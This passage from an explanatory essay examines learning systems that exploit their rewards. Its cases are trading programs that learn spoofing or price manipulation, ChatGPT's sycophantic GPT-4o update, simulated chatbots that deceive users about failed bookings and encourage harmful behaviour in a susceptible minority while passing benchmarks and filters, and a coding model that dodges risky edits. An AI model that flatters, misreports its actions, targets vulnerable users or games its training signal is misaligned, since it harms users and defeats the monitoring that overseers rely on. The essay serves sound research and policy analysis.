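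Field evidence exists for pricing software, but not for these trading strategies. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations that seemed to have adopted it raised their margins only if they had local competitors. In areas with only two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This suggests that the software weakened competition. However, the economists had to infer which stations used it from changes in pricing patterns, and they could not see whether it had learned to punish price cuts.

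Colluding is also easier for petrol stations than for traders in a financial market, because stations display their prices and a rival can see exactly who made a cut and when. A speculator sees only a price that reflects its rivals' orders mixed with everyone else's. Goldstein acknowledges that outsiders have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they cannot yet make the equivalent comparison between markets where one firm has adopted a learning program and markets where several have.

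## Learned price manipulation and the learning systems in live markets

A trading program can profit from its own effect on prices without a partner. Suppose it buys 1,000 shares at $100 and sells them at $102. It makes $2,000 whether good news or its own buying raised the price. The reward depends on the prices it paid and received, but not on what the price would have been without its orders. Training therefore reinforces causing a price rise in the same way as predicting one.

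A trader's own orders usually move the price against them. Buying makes the rest of the order more expensive, and selling lowers the price of whatever is left to sell, so someone who buys shares only to sell them again should expect to lose money. Manipulation is profitable only if the price rises more while the trader is buying than it falls while they are selling. This can happen when trend followers join in the buying, as in the simulated bubbles, or when small orders move the price more per share than large ones do. Spoofers can move the price at almost no cost by placing large orders that they plan to cancel.

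### Spoofing as a ready-made move

In *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015), Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard worked out when a trader who cares only about reward would spoof. The trader buys and sells two futures contracts to reach a target level of growth. The model represents the possible portfolios as squares on a small grid. Each move to a neighbouring square reduces the trader's reward by 1, and reaching the target adds 1. An obstacle on one square represents a contract that too few people are trading. The trader can go around the obstacle or make a manipulative trade that shifts it to another square.

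From one square, the trader needs two moves to reach the target by spoofing and four by trading honestly. If both kinds of move cost the same, spoofing is the best choice there. When the researchers raised the cost of every manipulative move to 4.53, to represent a fine, honest trading became the best choice everywhere. Making manipulation less reliable worked less well. Even when a manipulative move shifted the obstacle only one time in ten, it was still among the best moves on several squares.

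In this model, the trader pays the fine every time it spoofs. If regulators caught only one spoof in a hundred, they would have to set the fine a hundred times as high to have the same effect on a trader that bases its decisions on average costs.

The model can't show that a program would discover spoofing. The researchers supplied it as a single ready-made move and wrote the rule that makes it work. They used value iteration, which calculates the best move from complete knowledge of the rules, so the trader didn't learn by trial and error. They also acknowledge that they chose this grid because manipulation might not be the best strategy on other grids.

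### A market that rewards small orders

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, gave their program no such move. It chooses only how much to buy or sell in each of 21 periods, and it must finish with no shares. If it trades $v_t$ shares, with a negative number for a sale, the price changes by this rule:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \theta\,\mathrm{sign}(v_t)\,|v_t|^{\delta} + \sigma \xi_t$$

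The program pays or receives $S_{t-1} + \kappa v_t$ per share. Here $\theta$ sets the lasting effect of an order, $\kappa$ sets a temporary cost that grows with the order's size, and $\sigma\xi_t$ is random noise. In the experiments $\delta$ is 0.1, so an order twenty times as large moves the price only 1.35 times as far.

To see why this allows manipulation, suppose a program buys one share in each of 20 periods, starting at a price of $100, and then sells all 20 at once. The temporary cost is 0.1 cents for each share in an order, and there is no noise.

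| Lasting effect of an order | Average price paid | Price received | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cents for each share in it | $100.020 | $100.020 | $0 |
| 1 cent, whatever its size | $100.096 | $100.180 | $1.68 |

In the second market, twenty tiny purchases raise the price by 20 cents, and the program sells everything near the top.

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained the program by deep reinforcement learning over 500 practice rounds. It observed only the time, the price and how many shares it held. It learned to buy throughout the first 20 periods and sell everything in the last. For comparison, they modelled a trader who knows the form of the price rule but has to estimate $\theta$, $\kappa$ and $\delta$, and then calculates the best strategy from those estimates. The estimates come from records of 500 or 5,000 large purchases, each carried out at an even pace.

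The table gives average profits over 1,000 new simulated price paths, in ten-thousandths of the unit of price. The columns are three levels of volatility.

| Method | σ = 0.0168 | σ = 0.003 | σ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy found using the true price rule | 48 | 25 | 23 |
| Rule estimated from 5,000 purchases | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Rule estimated from 500 purchases | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
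| Reinforcement learning, 500 rounds | 11 | 5 | 5 |

Estimation error can cause a trader with little data to lose heavily. At the middle level of volatility, the standard error of the estimate of $\kappa$ from 500 purchases was as large as $\kappa$. A trader who underestimates $\kappa$ places orders that are far too big, and the temporary cost rises with the square of their size. At the maximum of 15 shares a period, this cost would be about 1.35 over the whole exercise, hundreds of times the best available profit. The learning program avoided such losses by trading in small amounts, but it earned only about a fifth as much as the best strategy.

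The learned strategy's profits were statistically significant at the two lower levels of volatility. At the highest level, which was based on real data for Microsoft shares, no method made a statistically significant profit. The learned strategy may still have had a small advantage there. If its true average profit was 0.0005, as in the calmer markets, it would take roughly 30,000 repetitions to distinguish that profit from luck.

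The price rule is also unusually favourable to manipulation. Many studies find that large trades move prices less per share than small ones, but Schmitt cites a square-root relationship, or a $\delta$ of 0.5, which is higher than the rule's value. Under Tsaknaki and colleagues' formula for a simple buy-then-sell strategy, raising $\delta$ alone to 0.5 cuts the best profit by about 95%.

The published reward raises a more basic doubt about what the program learned. The formula is

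$$r_t = S_t v_t - \kappa v_t^2$$

which counts the price of a purchase as income when it should be a cost. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that this sign explains why the program buys first. When they reversed it, the program sold first and bought the shares back at the end. In both versions, it kept making whichever trade paid immediately until the rules forced it to close its position. It may therefore never have learned that its orders moved the price.

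One way to apply the test of agency-like behaviour would be to retrain the program with $\theta$ set to zero, so that its orders had no lasting effect. If it still bought for 20 periods, it would fail the test, even though the same orders profitably manipulate the price in the original market. The paper doesn't report retraining the program this way.

Tsaknaki and colleagues describe an earlier study by Mizuta in which an algorithm came closer to discovering manipulation itself. In 2020 Mizuta ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies strategies and keeps the most successful, in an artificial market with trend followers. The algorithm found a pump-and-dump strategy, in which a trader buys to push the price up and then sells to the people who follow. Here too, the researcher had supplied the trend followers that the strategy depended on.

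### What learns in live markets

Evidence about live systems comes mostly from the industry and its supervisors. *AI in Trading* (2026), by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, is based on discussions with FMSB members. It reports that firms mostly use AI for small parts of larger trading systems, such as forecasting prices and volumes or recommending where to send an order. People supervise these systems and can intervene. At the time of the review, FMSB understood that nobody was using generative AI to trade directly.

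The review uses a currency dealer as an example of how reinforcement learning fits into a trading system. Language models turn news into signals, and other models use these signals and market data to forecast prices and measure risk. A reinforcement learning algorithm then chooses how to carry out trades and adjusts the prices offered to clients. Before any order reaches the market, separate software checks it against fixed limits on price, size and the firm's total position.

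In another of FMSB's examples, the agents have more freedom. Two firms each use a learning agent to make a market in the bonds of medium-sized companies. The agents change their prices and order sizes with little human input, and they keep learning from the results of their own trades. An agent might mistake a price move that it caused for a signal and trade even faster. It might also learn that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them helps fill its other orders. FMSB calls such unintended spoofing "conceptually possible".

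FMSB's examples are illustrations, and it names no firm and gives no trading results or retraining schedule for them. Its members also have an interest in showing that their existing controls are adequate. Those controls limit how much a program can lose or disrupt the market at once, but they are poorly suited to catching manipulation, because a program could push up a price through many small purchases while staying within every limit on order size. FMSB recommends additional controls that look for prohibited patterns of trading.

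One learning system has a public description because it belongs to an exchange. In 2023 US regulators approved a Nasdaq order type that briefly delays each order before it can trade. A model trained by reinforcement learning adjusts the length of the delay. The model can change nothing else, and because it holds no shares, it can't profit from moving a price.

In *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, is more worried than FMSB. It describes brokers using self-learning models to split up large orders and adjust the speed of trading, usually to get clients a better average price. Market makers use the models to forecast short-term price moves. But fully autonomous trading agents are not widespread, and people normally approve and govern what the models do.

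The AFM explains how such a model could learn to spoof. A program that wants to sell might find that if it places buy orders first, it attracts other buyers and gets a higher price. A reward for good prices does not distinguish this from better timing. Building a rule against manipulation into the reward may not be enough, because the model can find a way around it and later training can weaken it. The AFM gives the example of a boat-racing game in which the program exploited its reward by circling to collect bonus points and never finished the race.

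Neither review documents a live trading system that learned to manipulate a market. The closest real case in the public record is Sarao's, but he designed his spoofing program himself.

The AFM also warns about a strategy that lies between forecasting a price and moving it. If a pension fund buys steadily for an hour, a learning program might recognise the pattern, buy ahead of the fund and sell to it at a higher price. The program profits from a correct forecast, but its purchases also raise the price the fund pays. If this happens often, large investors may move their trading to less transparent venues, which would make public prices less informative.

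### Why tests on old prices miss manipulation

Firms commonly test a trading program on past prices before using it. Schmitt calls a model's average error on past prices its *historical risk*, its average error once people trade on its forecasts its *deployment risk*, and the difference between them the *feedback gap*. Schmitt proves that the gap can't be large if the model's trades are small or the price barely responds to them. This limit doesn't depend on how complex the model is, so even a simple model may be unsafe to judge on old data if it controls a lot of money.

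Schmitt's two forecasters switch rank once the amount of money following them, multiplied by that money's effect on the price, passes 0.6. At 0.81, the forecaster that was better on old data has an avoidable squared error of 0.66, compared with 0.30 for the other.

A program trained only on recorded prices can't learn to manipulate them, because its orders don't change the recording. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to manipulate stays hidden. For the same reason, a test on recorded prices can't show whether the program will manipulate once it can learn from live trading. Training in a simulator that includes the program's effect on prices could reveal the incentive, as could an outer loop in which the firm runs several programs live and keeps the most profitable.

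Schmitt proposes randomising some trades to remedy the feedback gap, but this would also produce the data a learning program needs to find out how to move the price.

### Which trader uses which algorithm

Outsiders generally can't link a suspicious pattern to a learning system. Public market data show the prices and sizes of orders but usually not who placed them. Regulators can trace orders to accounts, as Kirilenko and colleagues did with the exchange's confidential records of the flash crash, but knowing the account doesn't identify the algorithm behind an order. In FMSB's currency example, a single order reflects a news model, a price forecast, a risk model, a learned execution rule and a set of fixed limits.

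Different programs can also produce the same orders. Tsaknaki and colleagues' program bought steadily for 20 periods, as would an ordinary program that a fund had set to buy at an even pace, and neither would stand out in the order book. The AFM adds that some systems randomise their timing or spread their orders across venues, and that a self-learning program's behaviour can drift while its code stays the same.

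To find out whether training produced a trading pattern, a regulator would have to know when the program last retrained and what its reward was. The AFM wants firms to record each version of a model, its retraining history, any change to its objective and every human intervention. With these records, a regulator could check whether a pattern of cancelled orders began just after a retraining. If it did, the firm could retrain the program in a simulator where cancelled orders don't affect the price and see whether the pattern disappears.

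### Intent in manipulation law

The US ban on spoofing in futures markets covers people who place an order intending to cancel it before it trades. Intent matters because traders constantly cancel orders for ordinary reasons, such as a change in the price. Sarao's emails to the software company were evidence of his intent. If a program had learned to spoof from its profits, there might be no such emails, and its engineers could truthfully say they had asked only for better prices.

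A program that raises prices through real purchases is even harder to address legally. It doesn't cancel its orders, so the ban on spoofing doesn't apply. Broader US rules against manipulation generally require intent or at least recklessness. A firm that saw the pattern and left the program running might be reckless, but a firm that never checked would have a better defence, so firms have little incentive to check.

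European law relies less on intent. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals, and the AFM notes that it also covers "any other behaviour" with that effect. A trader can defend some of these trades by showing a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice, so the purpose of a trade still matters, and someone has to establish what a learned program's purpose was.

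The AFM insists that firms remain accountable for what their models do, however complex the technology. It proposes registering a person or company as responsible for each agent that can place orders. Registration would establish who is responsible, but a court would still have to decide whether the trading was manipulation.

The test of agency-like behaviour could provide evidence of purpose without assuming that a program has a mind. But a legitimate execution program would also pass, because it sells slowly to avoid pushing the price down and might sell everything at once if its sales didn't affect the price. A court would also need to know whether the program made money by moving the price or saved money by limiting its effect on the price.

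### The Bank of England's warnings

The Bank of England has worried more about what learning programs might do in a crisis than about individual offences. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the stability of the British financial system, explained the concern in a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). He imagined a program that trades by predicting how other traders will behave. It might learn that unstable markets offer the biggest profits, and so learn to make a shock worse.

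Such a program could behave well on ordinary days, because it would act on what it had learned only under stress. If a serious shock comes once in 500 trading days, a six-month live trial has only about a one-in-five chance of including one. Replaying an old crisis wouldn't help much, since the recorded prices can't respond to the new program's orders. Hall recommended testing programs in simulated markets alongside other learning agents, and searching for conditions that make them amplify a shock.

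He also suggested training the programs on the regulators' rule book and testing whether they had learned to comply or only to avoid being caught. He thought every firm should set loss limits and keep a human overseer with a *kill switch*, which shuts the program down. Hall stressed that he was describing a possible future and was not seeing these risks in the market at the time. He understood that firms often used deep learning to find trading signals, then acted on them with simpler, more predictable programs.

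In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected this in an April 2026 letter, saying it was already running simulations that focused on whether AI agents would herd. Insurance Journal covered the letter in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

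In June, Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor responsible for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She based her description of current use on FMSB's review, so the Bank's reassurance is not independent of the industry's. She also doubted that a person could realistically approve everything an agent does, and said that existing rules had not been written with autonomous agents in mind.

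*Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported in September that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wanted a kill switch for AI before new rules arrived. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported Hall's warning in November that autonomous trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Later that month, the Financial Policy Committee assessed what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, as *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports. These warnings concern what could happen, and none of them describes a learning system that has already disrupted a market.

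A firm can use a kill switch to stop a program that has begun to trade erratically. But if many firms did so in the same minute, the market would lose buyers just when they were needed, as it did during the private pauses in 2010. Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide switch that limits or stops trading, similar to a circuit breaker. That would avoid the problem of firms withdrawing one by one, but somebody would still have to notice an emergency, and a program that had learned to earn a small, steady profit by nudging prices might never cause one.

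## Chatbots trained on their users' reactions

Training a chatbot on users' reactions can shape the wording of every reply, because a chatbot composes its own messages, whereas a recommender chooses among videos or posts that people have already made. In April 2025 OpenAI added such training to ChatGPT and withdrew the updated version within days.

### The GPT-4o update

The update changed GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first trains its models to imitate good responses, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. It also included fresher data and changes to memory.

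The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning more inclined to please people at the expense of candour. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, and users' ratings put the flattering one 4 points ahead. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the flattering answer wins when

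$$4w > 2(1-w)$$

or when $w$ is above one third. Three changes that each had the effect of moving 12% of the weight to the ratings would leave the candid answer ahead if engineers tested them separately, but not if they combined them. This fits OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial individually.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called this "the wrong call".

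The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it measured success partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people rate flattery highly, a model that learns to flatter from their ratings will also do well in a test that counts those ratings. OpenAI gave less weight to the testers' impressions, which did not depend on the ratings.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI saw that the model's behaviour was a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

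The withdrawal reversed all the changes at once, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed. To find out, OpenAI could train the same update without the ratings reward and compare the two versions. OpenAI's account gives no figures and does not explain whether the reward came from ratings of the new model's own responses or from a model that predicted ratings using older ones. There is also no evidence that the update changed what people wanted. Many people already like being agreed with, so the choice of reward is enough to explain the behaviour.

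In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This could discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But it would also reward a chatbot for making people rely on it more, which is the same drawback that a longer horizon has in a video feed.

### Simulated users with a susceptible minority

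Six months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training on ratings might do in the worst cases. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that already had safety training and almost always behaved well. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The conversations lasted one or two turns and started from about 128,000 different prompts.

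The training method, a repeated version of *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* (KTO), needs only a good or bad label for each conversation. In each round, the chatbot talks to the simulated users, and the researchers keep the conversations with especially high or low ratings. KTO makes replies like those in the highly rated conversations more likely and replies like those in the low-rated ones less likely. The updated chatbot produces the conversations for the next round.

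| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage it and leave out the risks |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Replies that did not mention the error | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | Conversations in which they tried it and enjoyed it | To play down the risks so that they would try it |
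| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the method explores only through the ordinary randomness of the chatbot's replies. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about a drug problem wants harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy setting into a "gameable" group, who rewarded harmful support, and a majority who did not. A short written background described each gameable user as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and each of the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the rest appropriate advice. The result held even when the chatbot was not told that those users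 were gullible.

Some arithmetic shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose that harmful encouragement raises the rating from a gameable user by $g$ and lowers the rating from anyone else by $l$. A chatbot that had to treat everyone alike would gain from it only if

$$0.02\,g > 0.98\,l$$

which requires $g$ to be more than 49 times $l$. If the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, it pays no penalty with the majority, and any positive $g$ is enough. The size of the group then affects only how many examples training has to learn from. Paid raters are safer in this respect, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate its reply and can learn only what works on raters in general.

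The difference in treatment is strong evidence of agency-like behaviour. The same trained model gave harmful advice to the kind of users who had rated such advice highly and proper advice to the rest, even when two users were nearly identical. The remaining step would be to retrain the chatbot with the gameable group rating replies like everyone else, and check that the harmful advice disappeared.

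### Safeguards that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The examples did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the harmful behaviour was decreasing.

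Even without that remedy, the tests detected harmful behavior poorly. Scores often didn't change after training on gameable users, and when only 2% of users were gameable, they matched the original model's. General tests seldom contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies.

As another safeguard, Williams and colleagues used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data before each round. They tried asking it a plain question about harm, giving it a longer list of principles, having it rate conversations on a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and using the rejected conversations as bad examples. These filters often helped, but none was clearly best.

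In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But a subtler tactic still earned reward, so the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy and political settings, the filter recognised most of the harmful replies, but training on the borderline conversations that remained still taught the chatbot to produce them.

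When the researchers asked trained models to reason in private before replying, they nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. A developer who searched this reasoning for hostile plans would have found few. But the reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply, so it is weak evidence for or against harmful intent.

The users in this experiment were all simulated. Like the recommender simulations, it assumes that the weakness exists and shows that a model will learn to exploit it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their users are not representative and that one of the four settings, advice on trying something harmful, is unrealistic. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real people reward harmful replies, which is easier to believe. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with human evaluators, in which training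 on feedback led models to mislead people about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

Williams and colleagues add that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests a link, but the cases are few, and companion apps may attract more vulnerable people in the first place.

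### Writing a message instead of choosing one

A video feed can exploit a weakness only if someone has already uploaded a clip that does so, whereas a chatbot can write a message for one person in response to what that person has just revealed. The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation used a quarter of its recommendations to find out which way a reader leaned, but a chatbot may learn this from a single message. Unlike a recommender, a chatbot can also misreport its own actions, as in the failed bookings.

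Chatbots also start with more knowledge. A recommender has to learn from thousands of viewings that a clip changes what people watch next. A language model has already learned from human writing what flattery and reassurance look like, so training only has to make them more frequent. This probably explains why a few rounds were enough, while simple Q-learners often need millions of steps.

The lesson about horizons applies only partly to chatbots. Changing a user's tastes increases reward only later, but flattery earns a thumbs-up immediately, so training rewards it even in a myopic chatbot. Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm when they extended the horizon from one or two steps to as many as ten, but training was too unstable at the longer horizons for this to be strong evidence.

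They call the behaviour *feedback gaming* rather than "tampering", which they reserve for deeper and more lasting changes in a person, such as changes in values. The man whom the chatbot encourages to take drugs, for example, already wanted to take them. The setting where the chatbot persuades hesitant people to try something harmful comes closer to tampering, because their later ratings depend on what it has led them to do.

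### Coding assistants that learn from acceptance

The companies that publish most about training on live reactions make tools for programmers. Cursor's Tab model suggests the next change to a piece of code, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions, using more than 400 million requests a day.

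Their simplified reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should stay silent whenever $p$ is below 25%. The real reward also takes account of the size of a suggestion and of possible follow-up suggestions elsewhere in the code.

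YouTube's engineers had to correct for logs that came from older recommenders. Cursor largely avoids this problem by releasing each new version and collecting data from it within 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79 and accept about 30. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected, which is useful and doesn't require influencing them.

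Acceptance is still only a proxy, because a programmer can accept code with a fault that nobody notices until later. Some companies also measure what happens after acceptance, such as whether programmers keep the code. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 20% rise in characters accepted and then kept, alongside a 12% rise in acceptance. In an A/B test of Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, 2.28% more of its edits stayed in the code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

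Composer learned to issue invalid commands and to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits. Jackson and colleagues say that such tricks are a bigger risk in live training but are also more likely to be exposed, because real users are trying to get work done and will not put up with them. On their view, each trick helps reveal a flaw in the training. The engineers noticed through monitoring that Composer was avoiding risky edits.

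That argument is convincing when failure is obvious to the user, as it often is with code, but much weaker for a chatbot whose users enjoy being misled or can't see what went wrong. Monitoring also works best on tricks that affect everybody. If a model stopped making edits for 2% of its users, after making them in half of those users' requests, the overall rate would fall by only one percentage point.

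### How far a chatbot can move opinion

None of these systems shows how much a chatbot can change what people believe, but Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

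Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument.

The larger effect may not last. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with AI immediately moved opinions by 12.9 points. When they contacted the same people again in September 2026, the effect was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of expert human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. If the 21-point effect faded in the same proportion, about 3 points would remain. In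 *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that the strong effects in such studies have not appeared in the real world.

The covert effect is also smaller than the 0.12 standard deviation shift in views among people who switched on X's algorithm for seven weeks. The comparison is loose because the two studies asked about different subjects. But a feed can show political content at any time, whereas this chatbot could discuss politics only after its user brought it up.

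Velez and colleagues set up the chatbot in their experiment to argue. It did not learn from users' reactions which arguments worked or whom to use them on. In a study described by the London School of Economics, chatbots with extra training in persuasion were up to 51% more convincing than those without it, but even a gain of that size would raise a one-point effect only to about 1.5 points.

However, a small average shift can hide a large effect on a few people. A one-point shift means that, on balance, one person in a hundred changed sides, and that could be half of a susceptible 2%. A chatbot that had learned to recognise such people could target only them.

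Because people tend to reward agreement, training on thumbs-up ratings would also probably produce a chatbot that does the opposite of what this one did and makes users surer of what they already think. Velez and colleagues' comparison does not measure that effect. A company could measure it by randomly assigning volunteers to two versions of a chatbot, trained with and without the ratings reward, and asking both groups after two months how certain they were of their views.
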